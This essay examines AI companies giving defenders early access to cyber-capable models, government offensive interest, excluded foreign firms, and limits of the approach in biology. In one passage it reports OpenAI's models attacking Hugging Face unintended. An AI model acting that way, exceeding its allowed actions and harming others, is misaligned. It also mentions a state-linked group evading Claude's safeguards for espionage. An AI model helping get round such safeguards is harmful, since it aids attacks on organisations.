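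Both companies have clearly tried to put defenders ahead of criminals, but it is less clear that they have put defence ahead of their own government's offence. In its launch announcement, Anthropic mentioned continuing discussions with US officials about Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. These discussions show that the government was interested in the model's offensive capabilities, but not that it has used Mythos for an attack.

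A government has a reason to leave some software flaws unrepaired, because its spies can use a flaw only until somebody fixes it. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to report the flaws its agencies find or keep them for their own use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon leaves unclear whether the company would allow its models to be used to attack foreign computer networks, because the two limits it kept, on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, do not obviously cover such attacks.

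Some of the activities the companies permit also involve attacking systems. Professional testers attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find out whether somebody else could. Anthropic lets government testing teams apply to do this work if a person with authority over the system approves each test in advance. The rule makes sense, but Anthropic cannot easily check from outside whether the approval is genuine.

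The holders of these models can also lose control of them. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, though no one at OpenAI intended it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself. Open-weight models therefore help defenders who were not given early access, but they also shorten the head start of those who were.

Attackers were using AI before Mythos existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to help spy on about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude is a closed model, but the group evaded its safeguards, so defenders' head start could be shorter than the time open-weight models take to catch up.

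A run of critical flaws in October 2026 led some people to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment the danger from AI seemed to become real. He mentions reports that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched, but thinks this may be a sign that the system is working. A successful search by defenders would produce a surge of disclosures, though it would be a bad sign if attackers had found many of the flaws first.

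### Who is left out

The AI companies now strongly influence who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security business. A security firm might lose customers because a rival got a better model six months earlier. Small organisations could at first benefit only indirectly, by installing patches made by larger ones.

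Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, including some that large companies depend on. A volunteer can receive hundreds of AI-generated reports of flaws, and somebody still has to check each one. In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects, partly to automate scanning and repairs. The credits pay for more AI work but don't directly pay volunteers for their time.

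Chinese and Russian firms remain excluded from Anthropic's models. The security rationale is to keep a weapon from a rival, but the exclusion also denies a protective tool to firms whose products are used worldwide. Tenda and TOTOLINK, two of the Chinese firms with the most recorded flaws, make internet routers. Attackers take over large numbers of routers and cameras and use them together, so insecure Chinese routers can endanger an American bank that has repaired its own software.

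The exclusion may look threatening to the Chinese government. If American software becomes much harder to attack and Chinese software does not, the United States can attack with less fear of retaliation in kind, as with the missile shield. Shared software reduces this effect, since a Chinese company that uses Microsoft's products can install the same repairs as an American one. But an already suspicious government might pay more attention to the products its own firms could not repair.

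### Why biology is different

Much of Glasswing's promise depends on special features of software. Once a company has written a repair, it can send copies to millions of computers for almost nothing. A vaccine has to go through trials, and then somebody has to make and administer every dose. COVID-19 vaccine development was exceptionally fast, but about eleven months still passed between scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence and US regulators authorising the first vaccine. A head start of four to seven months would have ended before that vaccine was available. The British institute measured the lag only for cyber tasks and warns against applying it to other capabilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

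Searching for weaknesses is also riskier in biology. A software company can test a suspected flaw on an isolated computer, then repair the code and delete the exploit. To confirm that a new virus could overcome human immunity, researchers might have to create it, and an accident could then cause the disaster they wanted to prevent. They could not redesign the human body to remove the weakness. Publishing the discovery would warn other scientists, but it could also help an attacker long before anyone had a vaccine.

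Software companies can limit a tool to code that the customer owns. Nobody owns the human immune system, so an AI company would have no equally simple way to tell a biologist seeking a defence from one planning an attack. It could still offer only finished results, such as a vaccine design, and keep the virus designs hidden. Even then, giving a vaccine to one government alone could make an attack more attractive, as Curran and Eyal argue about secret vaccination. Microsoft's repairs carry less of this danger because the company also sends them to customers in rival countries.

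The difference is one of degree. Some old medical devices and factory controls are very hard to update, so their owners may have to isolate them from the internet. In biology, an AI company could give an early start to people working on masks, clean indoor air and outbreak detection without showing them how to make a pathogen. But factories would still have to make the equipment and builders install it, which would probably take years for clean air in most public buildings.
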